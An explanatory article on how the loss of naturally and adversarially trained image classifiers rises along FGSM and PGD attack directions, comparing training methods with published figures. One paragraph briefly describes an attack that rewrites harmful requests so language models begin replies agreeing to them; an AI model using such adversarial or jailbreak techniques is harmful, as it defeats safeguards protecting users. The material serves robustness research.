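# How the loss of natural and robust image classifiers rises along an adversarial attack direction

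## What does it mean to move an image along an attack direction?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Someone with access to the network can usually make it give the wrong class for a correctly classified picture by changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one an attack.

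An attack starts from one image and ends with another. A straight line of intermediate images joins the two, and we can measure how badly the classifier does at each point along it. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports these measurements for networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting curve rises very steeply for an ordinary network and much more gently for one whose training included attacked images.

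### The loss as a function of the image

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size in ImageNet experiments, is a list of 150,528 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Call this list x and the true class y. The network turns x into 1,000 scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the true class receives:

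L(x, y) = −ln p(y)

If the true class gets a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of one half it is 0.69, and it has no upper limit. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes would incur a loss of ln 1000, or 6.9, on every image, and this is the benchmark for random guessing. Above 6.9 the true class holds less than a thousandth of the probability, so some other class must hold more and the answer is certainly wrong. Below 0.69 the true class holds more than half and the answer is certainly right. In between, the loss alone does not settle it. (This applies to single images. An average can pass 6.9 because a minority of images have enormous losses.)

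An attack changes the image while the network's weights, its adjustable parameters, stay fixed, which is the reverse of training. The loss can look quite different depending on which of the two varies. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared two networks of the same design that both reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Under attack, one kept 44.71% accuracy and the other 0.0%. Plotted against the weights, both networks' loss surfaces were wide and flat, with no obvious difference between them. Plotted against the pixels, the fragile network's loss had a deep, narrow valley around the original image, and the robust network's valley was much broader.

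### Slope, size and bend

The input gradient, written ∇L, is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the 150,528 pixel values. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes when one value changes. For a small change δ to the image,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

where the dot means: multiply entry by entry and add up.

Three norms measure the size of a gradient or a change to an image. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. Attackers in this literature mostly limit the L∞ norm of the change to a perturbation budget, ε. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then rescales to lie between 0 and 1. A budget of 4/255 therefore lets a value of 120 become anything from 116 to 124, a change that is hard to see. But a perturbation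 that uses the whole budget on every value has an L2 norm of about 6.1 and an L1 norm of about 2,360, compared with an L∞ norm of only 0.016, because the L1 and L2 norms combine the small changes across all of the image's many values.

The slope differs from place to place, and the input Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, describes how. It adds a term to the approximation:

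L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvalues of H give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them in absolute value is the spectral norm, ‖H‖. For an ImageNet picture, H has more than 22 billion entries, too many to write out in practice. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) instead takes the gradient at two nearby points and divides the difference by the distance between them. The choice of distance matters because many networks consist of linear operations and ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear in the pixels, so their second derivatives are zero at almost every point, but the gradient jumps wherever two linear pieces meet. Only a comparison of gradients over a finite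 distance detects these jumps.

There is a further snag with raw Hessian norms. Multiply a loss by ten and its Hessian grows tenfold, though the shape of the surface is the same. Robust networks have small gradients, so their Hessians would tend to be small in any case. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divided one by the other:

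C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / ‖∇L(x)‖₂

This ratio is the normalized curvature, C. A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Over a step of length r, the slope term is at most ‖∇L‖₂ r and the bend term is at most ½‖H‖r², so the ratio of the second bound to the first is Cr/2. If C = 2, the bend can contribute at most a tenth as much as the steepest slope over a step of length 0.1, and at most the same amount over a step of length 1. Like the gradient, C describes a single point and may differ nearby.

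### From a gradient to an attack

If the linear approximation holds, the most damaging change within the budget is easy to find. Each pixel value contributes its derivative times its own change, so one should push every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

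x′ = x + ε sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so a pixel value with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a huge derivative. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier of two classes, but for a deep network it is an approximation based on the slope at the starting point, though often a good one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make a network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a large ε of 0.25.

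The obvious improvement is to take smaller steps and look at the slope again after each. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this as the basic iterative method, which moves each pixel value by one level out of 255 per step and clips the result so that it stays within the budget. The form in general use today is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work:

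xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 4 levels and the step size is 2 levels. Two upward steps take it to 122 and then 124. A third would take it to 126, so the projection puts it back at 124. If the derivative for that pixel has changed sign by the fourth step, the value returns to 122. The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-5 takes five. Many versions start from a random point within the budget rather than the clean image.

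### Two training objectives

Natural training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unmodified images small:

minimize over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

Adversarial training, in the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, puts a maximization inside the average:

minimize over θ: average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack. At each training step, PGD modifies the images to raise the current network's loss, and the weights are then updated to lower the loss on those modified images. This slows training considerably. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 2.9 seconds per batch for adversarial training with a three-step attack, against 0.75 seconds for natural training. They also studied gradient norm regularization, which requires less computation.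 It trains on clean images only and adds the L1 norm of the input gradient to the training objective.

### Path and trajectory

Plotting a network's outputs along an attack direction goes back at least to Goodfellow and colleagues. They took an image of a handwritten 4, computed the FGSM direction once, and plotted the ten class scores as ε varied from negative to positive. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few kinks, and once the wrong class scored higher than the right one, it continued to do so over a wide range of ε. From this they argued that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions rather than small, scattered pockets. The method has hardly changed since, though their plot covered only one image and a naturally trained network, and showed scores rather than loss.

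For a multi-step attack there are two different things one might plot. The attack path is the straight line from the clean image x to the attacked image x′:

x + t(x′ − x), with t from 0 to 1

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use the straight path. They run PGD-5 once with a budget of 4/255 and then scale the finished perturbation down, so the largest possible change at t = ½ is 2/255. The attack trajectory is instead the sequence of images x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on that PGD visits while it runs. In the example above, the pixel goes from 120 up to 124 and back to 122 along the trajectory, but straight from 120 to 122 along the path.

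Because a path has a proper distance scale, it is well suited to measuring how fast the loss rises away from the clean image and whether it rises steadily. It can also reveal problems that a test at the endpoint alone would miss. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that had undergone catastrophic overfitting, a failure in which a network trained against a single-step attack withstands that attack and almost no other. Along the FGSM direction, the network's accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255, so testing only the larger step would have made it look robust.

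The attack optimizes only the endpoint of a path, not the points along it. An attacker with a budget of 2/255 would not generally choose the midpoint of a path computed for 4/255, so the loss at the midpoint can only understate the worst case at the smaller budget. The loss also need not rise from the start. Mądry and colleagues found some adversarial perturbations that had a negative dot product with the loss gradient at the clean image, and along such a path the loss must fall at first. They also found that PGD runs from different random starting points end far apart, in nearly orthogonal directions, but at very similar losses, so chance affects the path's direction much more than its final loss.

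A trajectory is better suited to questions about the attack, such as how many steps it needs, whether successive gradients agree, and when the label first changes. Its horizontal axis counts steps, and once many pixels have reached the limit of the budget, further steps change the image without moving it much further from the clean one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step trajectories for small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. Two adversarially trained networks, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2, had nearly the same average loss at the end, 0.388 and 0.440. Yet under attack at ε = 0.2, the first had 8.35% accuracy and the second 68.24%. Durgule concludes that average loss curves do not rank networks by robustness. This seems a little too strong, because the trajectories used a budget of 0.1, and at that budget the two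 networks' accuracies were also close (72.98% and 75.26%). The comparison does show that a curve recorded at one budget may not show what happens at a larger one.

### Why a random direction is a different test

How much a perturbation raises the loss depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each pixel value, whether to add or subtract ε. The result has the same L1, L2 and L∞ norms as an FGSM perturbation, but the pixel values' contributions to the loss have random signs and mostly cancel. In the linear approximation, their sum is zero on average and typically about ε‖∇L‖₂ in size, whereas FGSM makes every contribution positive and raises the loss by ε‖∇L‖₁. With d pixel values, the FGSM increase can be up to √d times the typical random change, or up to 388 times for an ImageNet picture.

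The decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if this boundary is not too curved, a step in a random direction must be on the order of √d times as long as the shortest adversarial step to change the label, where d is the number of input dimensions. If the attacker can search a random subspace with only 1% of those dimensions, the factor falls to about 10.

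Random and adversarial perturbations also differ in their effect when used for training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with a random ±ε added to every pixel and another with FGSM perturbations of the same size. The first still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained with neither. The second misclassified 17.9%.

A flat loss curve along a random direction is weak evidence of robustness. A steep curve along an attack direction is not necessarily unique to that direction. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 images for the nearest decision boundary, then repeated the search at right angles to all the directions already found, for up to 50 directions per image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next,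 and the boundary was also close along most mixtures of those directions. Random noise rarely points along them because 50 is still a small number compared with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

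## How do the loss and the gradient norm change between a clean and an attacked image?

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tracked how the loss and the input gradient change from clean ImageNet photographs to attacked ones. They used three networks with the same architecture but different kinds of training.

### The three networks

All three classifiers use Swin-B, the base size of the Swin Transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and relates nearby patches to one another. One had natural training, one had adversarial training with PGD-3 and a budget of 4/255, and one had gradient norm regularization. During adversarial training, each attack step could move a pixel value by 8/3 levels out of 255, so three steps could move it from one end of the budget to the other. Both robust models started from a public, naturally trained checkpoint and then trained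 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, which took about a week on eight GPUs.

Gradient norm regularization, which uses clean images only, has this objective:

minimize over θ: average of [ 0.8 L(x, y) + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇L(x, y)‖₁ ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is based on ε‖∇L‖₁, the amount by which FGSM would raise the loss if the loss were linear, so the penalty uses only the slope at the clean image to estimate how much an attack could raise the loss. The budget ε is again 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 is a standard deviation of ImageNet pixel values. Preprocessing divides pixel values by σ, so a change of 4/255 in the image becomes a change of about 0.07 in the network's input.

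If both weights were 1, the objective would be the linear estimate of the loss on an attacked image, which approximates what adversarial training minimizes but takes less compute. With weights of 0.8 and 1.2, the attack term counts 1.5 times as much as the clean term, which is equivalent to using the same linear estimate with a budget of 6/255.

Training lowers the penalty by differentiating the gradient norm with respect to the weights, which means differentiating through a gradient. This takes five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for natural training and eight for PGD-3 adversarial training (two for each attack step and two for the weight update). A batch took 1.85 seconds, also between the other two methods. Earlier penalties of this kind had done poorly on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their own success mainly to the smooth activation functions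 in Swin.

The three networks classified the following percentages of images correctly:

| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial (PGD-3) | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |
| Gradient norm regularization | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |

AutoAttack combines versions of PGD that use different loss functions, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the Square attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. PGD alone can miss nearby adversarial examples because the gradients are uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives this as its reason for using AutoAttack where an earlier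 study had used only PGD.

### The path

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss and the L1 gradient norm for 1,000 ImageNet validation images, along the straight path from each image to the attacked image x′ that PGD-5 produces. The position on the path is ε, measured in levels out of 255, which runs from 0 at the clean image to 4 at the attacked one, so x(ε) is the image a fraction ε/4 of the way along. At each ε, they averaged both quantities over the 1,000 images. PGD follows the gradients of the network under attack, so each image has a different x′ for each network, and the three curves are measured along different paths. The paths end at the budget used in adversarial training, so the adversarially trained network's entire curve lies inside the region where its training was meant to keep the loss low.

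### The loss

The naturally trained network's average loss quickly passes 6.9, the loss expected from random guessing. A few very large losses may account for part of that average, but nearly all the attacked images are misclassified. A ten-step PGD attack reduced the accuracy of a public, naturally trained Swin-B to 2.77%. AutoAttack reduces accuracy to zero with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, a quarter of the budget at the end of the path.

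The losses of the two robust networks are so far below this that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues plotted them again on a finer scale. Both losses increase along the path. The researchers call the increase significant, "despite their robustness", but give no figure for it in the text.

The accuracies under AutoAttack give an indirect idea of the shape. Adversarial training loses 4.7 percentage points over the first level, 5.1 over the second, and then about 5.6 per level up to 4/255. For gradient norm regularization the figures are 5.7, 5.8 and 7.3. So neither network has a safe zone around its images that ends abruptly at some distance. Images fail from the first level on, at a rate that picks up somewhat, and it picks up more for the network that trained only on clean images. (These are separate attacks at each budget, so they are not points on the interpolated path.)

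The two robust loss curves also cross. The adversarially trained network has the higher loss very close to the clean image and the lower loss further out. Accuracy follows the same pattern, with gradient norm regularization 0.58 points ahead on clean images, 0.42 points behind at 1/255 and 4.54 points behind at 4/255. This is roughly what one would expect from the objectives, because gradient norm regularization includes the clean loss as an explicit term, whereas this form of adversarial training lowers the clean loss only as a side effect of lowering the loss on attacked images.

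Because the curves cross, the ranking of the two networks depends on the distance at which they are compared. Clean images and tiny perturbations give the opposite ranking from the full budget.

### The gradient norm

The second set of curves helps to explain the first, since the gradient norm limits how fast the loss can rise at each point. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss curve for one image is

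dL/dε = ¼ ∇L(x(ε))·(x′ − x) ≤ ‖∇L(x(ε))‖₁ / 255

The inequality holds because no pixel value moves by more than 4/255 over the whole path. It becomes an equality only when every pixel value uses its full budget and always moves in the direction that raises the loss at that point. For example, with made-up numbers, if the gradient norm stayed at 51 along the whole path, the loss could rise by at most 0.8. If the norm grew steadily from 51 to 255, the loss could rise by at most 2.4. A growing gradient norm allows the loss to rise more steeply than the slope at the clean image would suggest, but does not guarantee that it will rise.

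Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the gradient norm of both robust networks grows well above its value at the clean image. The two networks have very similar norms at the clean image, but the one trained with gradient norm regularization "quickly becomes worse" away from it. Its normalized curvature also jumps relative to the other network's just outside the clean image.

In ten printed examples, the two robust versions of Swin-B have similar gradient norms on clean images. The conference version of the paper by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gives the L1 gradient norms for five of these images. They are 24, 15, 7, 4 and 11 with adversarial training, 21, 17, 9, 6 and 9 with gradient norm regularization, and between 3,217 and 5,930 with natural training. The poster by Rodriguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), *Characterising Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, gives the other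 five, most of them with much smaller norms. Over all ten images, adversarial training has the larger norm in five cases and gradient norm regularization in four, with one tie. The smallest norm under natural training, 422, is still more than 17 times the largest under either robust method. The images are illustrations rather than a random sample.

There is a theoretical reason to expect similar starting points. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) analyses an objective closely related to adversarial training, for two-layer ReLU networks and two classes. In the limit where the amount of data and the network width grow while the budget shrinks to zero, training selects a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss and, among those, one that minimizes the average L1 norm of the output's gradient plus a measure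 of complexity. So for tiny budgets, adversarial training acts much like an L1 gradient penalty. In the paper's experiments, adversarial training also lowered the average L1 norm at clean images. But Swin-B is very different from a two-layer network, and 4/255 is not a vanishing budget. This kind of result can explain the similarity at the clean image, but it does not address the separation further out.

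A stronger penalty at the clean image closes only part of the gap to adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried several weights and got the best result by raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 and lowering the loss term's to 0.6. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.58% to 52.48%, still 3.64 points short of adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. They also applied the penalty to images with Gaussian noise, to keep gradients small at random points near the photograph, but this improved robust accuracy by only about 0.4 points. The two networks seem to differ mostly along directions that random noise seldom takes, at some distance from the clean image, where a penalty on the clean gradient doesn't directly constrain the loss.

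### Weaknesses of the design

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues chose PGD-5, a weak attack, to save computation, and say that it suffices to separate the three networks. It probably ranks them correctly, since AutoAttack gives the same ranking. But an attack that stops early has usually not found the highest loss within the budget, so the measured rise is more likely too small than too large. More steps would help only up to a point. After 100 steps of PGD, the gradient norm regularized network still had about 54% accuracy, against 51.58% under AutoAttack. The gap can be wider, as in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), where a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. These differences in accuracy do not translate directly into loss, because an image can cross the decision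 boundary with a small change in loss, and some parts of AutoAttack do not try to maximize the cross-entropy.

The loss curve could also stay low merely because gradient norm regularization had made the gradients useless to an attacker (gradient masking), so that PGD followed poor directions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for this. The gradient norm regularized network correctly classified 63.59% of attacked images computed on the adversarially trained network. Attacks computed from its own gradients lowered its accuracy further, to the 54% given above, whereas with masked gradients one would expect the transferred attacks to do more damage. Doubling the number of iterations in most of AutoAttack increased its success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and further attacks with other loss functions added 0.08. For comparison, they trained a network with FGSM that did have masked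 gradients, and at one stage it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. I find no comparable sign of masking in the gradient norm regularized network.

The averages are less reliable because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate them. Suppose ten images start with a loss of 0.3 each, and an attack raises the loss of two to 10 and leaves the other eight alone. The average becomes 2.24, although eight images are still safe. It would also be 2.24 if the loss of every image had risen to 2.24, and then possibly none would be safe. This can matter in practice, as Durgule's two adversarially trained networks have similar average losses and very different accuracies at a larger budget.

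The sample also seems to include photographs that the networks misclassify before any attack, which would be over a fifth of the total for the robust networks. These images strongly affect the gradient curves. In the adversarially trained network, the gradient norms of clean images form two groups, with the misclassified images clustered at the large values, so the average at the start of the path combines many small norms with a minority of large ones. A rise in this average could mean that the gradients of most images are growing, or that a larger share of images is moving from the small-norm group to the large-norm group as the attack succeeds. Durgule avoided part of this difficulty by recording only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

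All the path curves are for Swin-B. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and its accuracies follow the same pattern. Gradient norm regularization gave higher accuracy on clean images (77.74% against 69.81%) and lower accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (39.60% against 42.05%). It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the loss curves cross in a similar way for that network. The size and steadiness of input gradients depend on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a gradient variation of 0.345 for a vision transformer, 0.268 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for a ResNet-18, so the shape of the Swin-B curves may not hold for convolutional networks.

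As already mentioned, the straight line can understate the worst case at budgets below 4/255. It also ends at 4/255. With a new 100-step attack at each budget up to 32/255, the accuracy of both robust networks keeps falling smoothly towards zero, and the gap between them stays below ten points.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on ImageNet since 2024. Rodríguez Muñoz's master's thesis, *Adversarial robustness without perturbations* (2024), covers the same work, so it is not an independent check. Later papers often plot the loss as a surface over two directions, one adversarial and one random. For the adversarial direction, Liu (2025), in *AdaGAT*, used PGD-20, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) used the gradient on CIFAR-10. Both used the plots to argue that a new training method gives a flatter surface than existing ones, rather than to compare natural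 with adversarial training. Durgule's 2026 set of trajectories comes closest to a repeat. There too, the loss climbed rapidly in the naturally trained network, which typically failed at the first attack step, and much more slowly in the adversarially trained ones. But those networks had only two convolutional layers and classified greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and Durgule recorded how well successive gradients aligned but not their size.

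## Do other models and attacks show the same pattern?

The ImageNet curves come from one architecture and one short attack. Other researchers have recorded the loss under attack on smaller images, mostly for convolutional networks and mostly along the attack trajectory rather than the straight path. They also find that the loss rises fast after natural training and much more slowly after adversarial training. Some of their results also show that loss curves can easily be misleading when comparing two robust networks.

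### Many attacks on one image

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on the same picture, each time from a different random point within the budget, and recorded the loss at every step. They did this for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, with a naturally trained and an adversarially trained network for each dataset. The loss follows a similar curve in every run, especially on CIFAR-10, rising and then leveling off after a few steps. It levels off at a far lower value in the adversarially trained networks.

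Twenty runs could miss a rare and much more damaging attack. For five images from each dataset, Mądry and colleagues therefore started PGD from 100,000 random points and ran each one until the loss stopped rising. The final losses formed narrow clusters without outliers, and were again much lower for the adversarially trained networks. So the low curves were not caused by unlucky starting points. The researchers acknowledge that there could still be isolated points of higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

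They also plotted the loss along straight paths for five CIFAR-10 images, in a smaller, earlier version of the ImageNet experiment. The budget was 8/255, and PGD took 100 small steps. Near the clean image, the loss sometimes rose faster along the FGSM path than along the PGD paths, but PGD always reached the higher loss at the edge of the budget. This is direct evidence that a path computed for a large budget can understate how much the loss can rise close to the image.

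Attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network raised the loss less than attacks computed on the network itself. Even so, PGD computed on the copy did more damage to the naturally trained network than FGSM computed directly on that network. The steep directions are therefore not specific to one set of weights.

The accuracies for the larger of their two CIFAR-10 architectures, at 8/255, are as follows (in percent):

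| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The accuracy of the network trained on PGD images drops another 4.2 points between 7 and 20 steps. The loss curves flatten early, but a small increase in loss is enough to change the predicted label of images close to the decision boundary. The network trained on FGSM images is another case of catastrophic overfitting. It is more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, and it misclassifies every PGD image.

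The attack's objective seems to matter less than the number of steps. Yu and colleagues plotted the margin (the score of the true class minus the highest other score) along three attack directions. One raised the cross-entropy loss, one moved the image towards the least likely class, and one lowered the margin. In a naturally trained network, the margin dropped steeply along all three, and the label could change within one pixel level out of 255. The plots show example images rather than averages, but they make it unlikely that the steep rise in loss is limited to attacks on the cross-entropy.

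### Loss and sharpness on CIFAR

In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an attack continues after the label has changed. They trained four convolutional architectures (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They attacked each naturally trained network with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and saved the image after every step.

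The loss rose throughout most of the attack in all four architectures and then levelled off. The plots extend to losses of 40 and more, whereas random guessing among ten classes would give a loss of 2.3. At a loss of 40, the true class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. On CIFAR-10, a second quantity, which Walter and colleagues call relative sharpness, rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero while the loss was still climbing. On CIFAR-100, it was already high at the clean image and also ended near zero. The "uncanny valley" of the title is this flat region where the network is wrong.

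It would be easy to conclude that the loss surface around the attacked image is flat in the pixels. But relative sharpness measures how the loss bends when the weights of one layer change. The layer is the last one, which multiplies a list of features φ by weights w to produce the class scores. With H_w for the matrix of second derivatives with respect to those weights, the definition is

κ = ‖w‖² Tr(H_w)

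where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the cross-entropy loss on a single image, the trace has a simple form:

Tr(H_w) = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²

Here pⱼ is the probability of class j. The weights do not change during an attack, so κ depends on the probabilities and the size of the features. The first sum is 0.9 if ten classes are equally likely, 0.5 if two classes have probability 0.5 each, and about 0.02 if one class has probability 0.99 and another 0.01.

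The true class does not appear in the formula. An attack usually starts at an image that the network classifies correctly and with confidence, so the first sum is small. At the decision boundary two classes tie, and the sum is large. Beyond the boundary a wrong class has nearly all the probability, and the sum shrinks again, normally much faster than the features can grow. The loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so it need not fall. If the wrong class has a probability of 0.99 and the true class 0.01, the loss is 4.6. If those probabilities change to 0.9999 and 0.0001, the loss doubles to 9.2 while the first sum becomes a hundred times smaller.

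In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, a later and longer version of the study, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) identify the peak with the decision boundary on these grounds. They also estimated sharpness in four earlier layers of the WideResNet, using 500 images, and found the same rise and fall. However, they go too far when they say that gradients nearly vanish in the flat valleys. By their own derivation, the gradient for the last-layer weights of class j is (pⱼ − yⱼ)φ, where yⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. When the network is confidently wrong, the gradient for the true class is close to −φ, which is as large as it can be for given features. It is close to zero only when the network is confidently right. The loss can therefore still rise steeply along a trajectory where sharpness is very low.

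The loss along a PGD trajectory must level off once PGD can find no higher loss within the budget, and this can happen at the budget's edge even where the loss slopes steeply. A plateau is therefore not evidence that the loss would stay level if the budget were larger.

### Attacks beyond the training budget

In the 2024 study, Walter and colleagues also trained nine WideResNets on each dataset, one naturally and the others adversarially with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They attacked every model at 12/255 with 20 steps, and then at 24/255 with 50 steps.

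Under a 12/255 attack, the networks with training budgets up to 3/255 behaved much like the naturally trained one, except that sharpness peaked later in the attack. The peak came later still for budgets of 4/255 and 5/255. For larger budgets, sharpness stayed high to the end. Going by the trace formula, these networks were still uncertain about the attacked images, so the attack had not yet pushed them into confident mistakes. A 24/255 attack did push them that far, and they also ended in the flat region.

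Adversarial training thus delays this sequence of events but does not prevent it. This is a modest finding about robustness, because 24/255 is three times the largest perturbation budget used in training, and the training objective does not constrain the loss that far from the clean image. The finding is more useful as a description of the loss curve, which rises slowly near the clean image and reaches large values further away.

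The later study also compares networks closer to the image, using attacks that limit the L2 norm. The radius was 0.025 for naturally trained networks and 0.5, or 20 times as large, for an adversarially trained ResNet. The curves had the same general form at both scales. The average trace was also similar, at about 0.6 for the naturally trained network and 1.0 for the adversarially trained one, even though attacks on the second had to go much farther. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher value to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks.

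The 2024 study extends the measurements to three language models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, each with about seven billion weights). The attack changed the text of a harmful request so that the model would begin its reply with a chosen phrase agreeing to the request. Over 100 steps, average sharpness rose and then slowly fell for Vicuna. Guanaco showed the same pattern less clearly, and sharpness stayed fairly high for Llama 2. These results provide little evidence about the rising loss, because this attack lowers the loss on the chosen phrase.

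### Changing the curve without changing the labels

In the later study, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant s, without any new training. This in effect multiplies every class score by s, which changes the model's confidence but not the order of the scores or the predicted class.

They computed attack trajectories on the original ResNet-18 and measured the loss of the rescaled networks on the same images. In their printed example, the loss at s = 0.5 rises from the first step, while at s = 50 it stays almost constant for a long stretch and then rises sharply. The label changes at the same point on both curves, although someone who saw only the curves would think the networks differed greatly in robustness.

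A calculation with two classes shows the reason. If the margin is m, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢᵐ). The table gives its value at two points on a path, before and after the label changes:

| Scale s | Loss at m = 2 (right) | Loss at m = −0.5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 5.01 |

Larger scores flatten the loss on the correct side of the boundary and steepen it on the wrong side.

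Rescaling can also make a standard attack fail without making the network any safer. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced the original network's accuracy to 0%, but at s = 100 the accuracy under the same attack was 93%, the same as on clean images. The adversarial examples found at s = 1 still fooled the rescaled networks every time. PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so a small gradient alone would not have stopped it. The most likely explanation is that the gradients became so small that the computer rounded them to zero. This is a clear case of gradient masking, and the loss curve from such an attack would be low and flat.

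The same arithmetic affects the comparison between natural and adversarial training. Part of the difference in their final losses must reflect confidence, since a less confident network has a lower loss for the same kind of mistake. But rescaling cannot explain the difference in accuracy. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the naturally trained network had 3.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack, while the adversarially trained network had 45.8% under the same attack. This leaves little doubt that the network with the lower loss curve is more robust.

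### Ranking two robust networks

Two adversarially trained networks can differ so little in loss that their confidence determines which one has the higher loss. Durgule's two robust Fashion-MNIST networks, which have similar loss curves, are an example. Their training objective weighted the losses on clean and attacked images equally. Each curve is an average over 3,000 images, with one random start per image.

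The final losses differed by about 12.5% and the areas under the two curves by 13.7%. A ranking by loss would slightly favour the network trained at 0.1. The accuracies favour the one trained at 0.2, as becomes clearer if one divides accuracy under attack by accuracy on clean images (86.02% and 84.43%) to estimate the share of correct answers that survive:

| Training budget | Final loss, attack at 0.1 | Surviving share, attack at 0.1 | Surviving share, attack at 0.2 |
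|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 85% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.440 | 89% | 81% |

Even at 0.1, where the loss was measured, the network with the higher loss classified more images correctly. The gap is small, and the accuracies come from a stronger test with three random starts, so the reversal may not mean much. The drop from 85% to 10% is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

Durgule also compared the gradients at successive steps. At the first step, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the other. The attack direction was therefore much steadier in the network that was far weaker at 0.2, so steady gradients, like a low loss, do not reliably indicate robustness.

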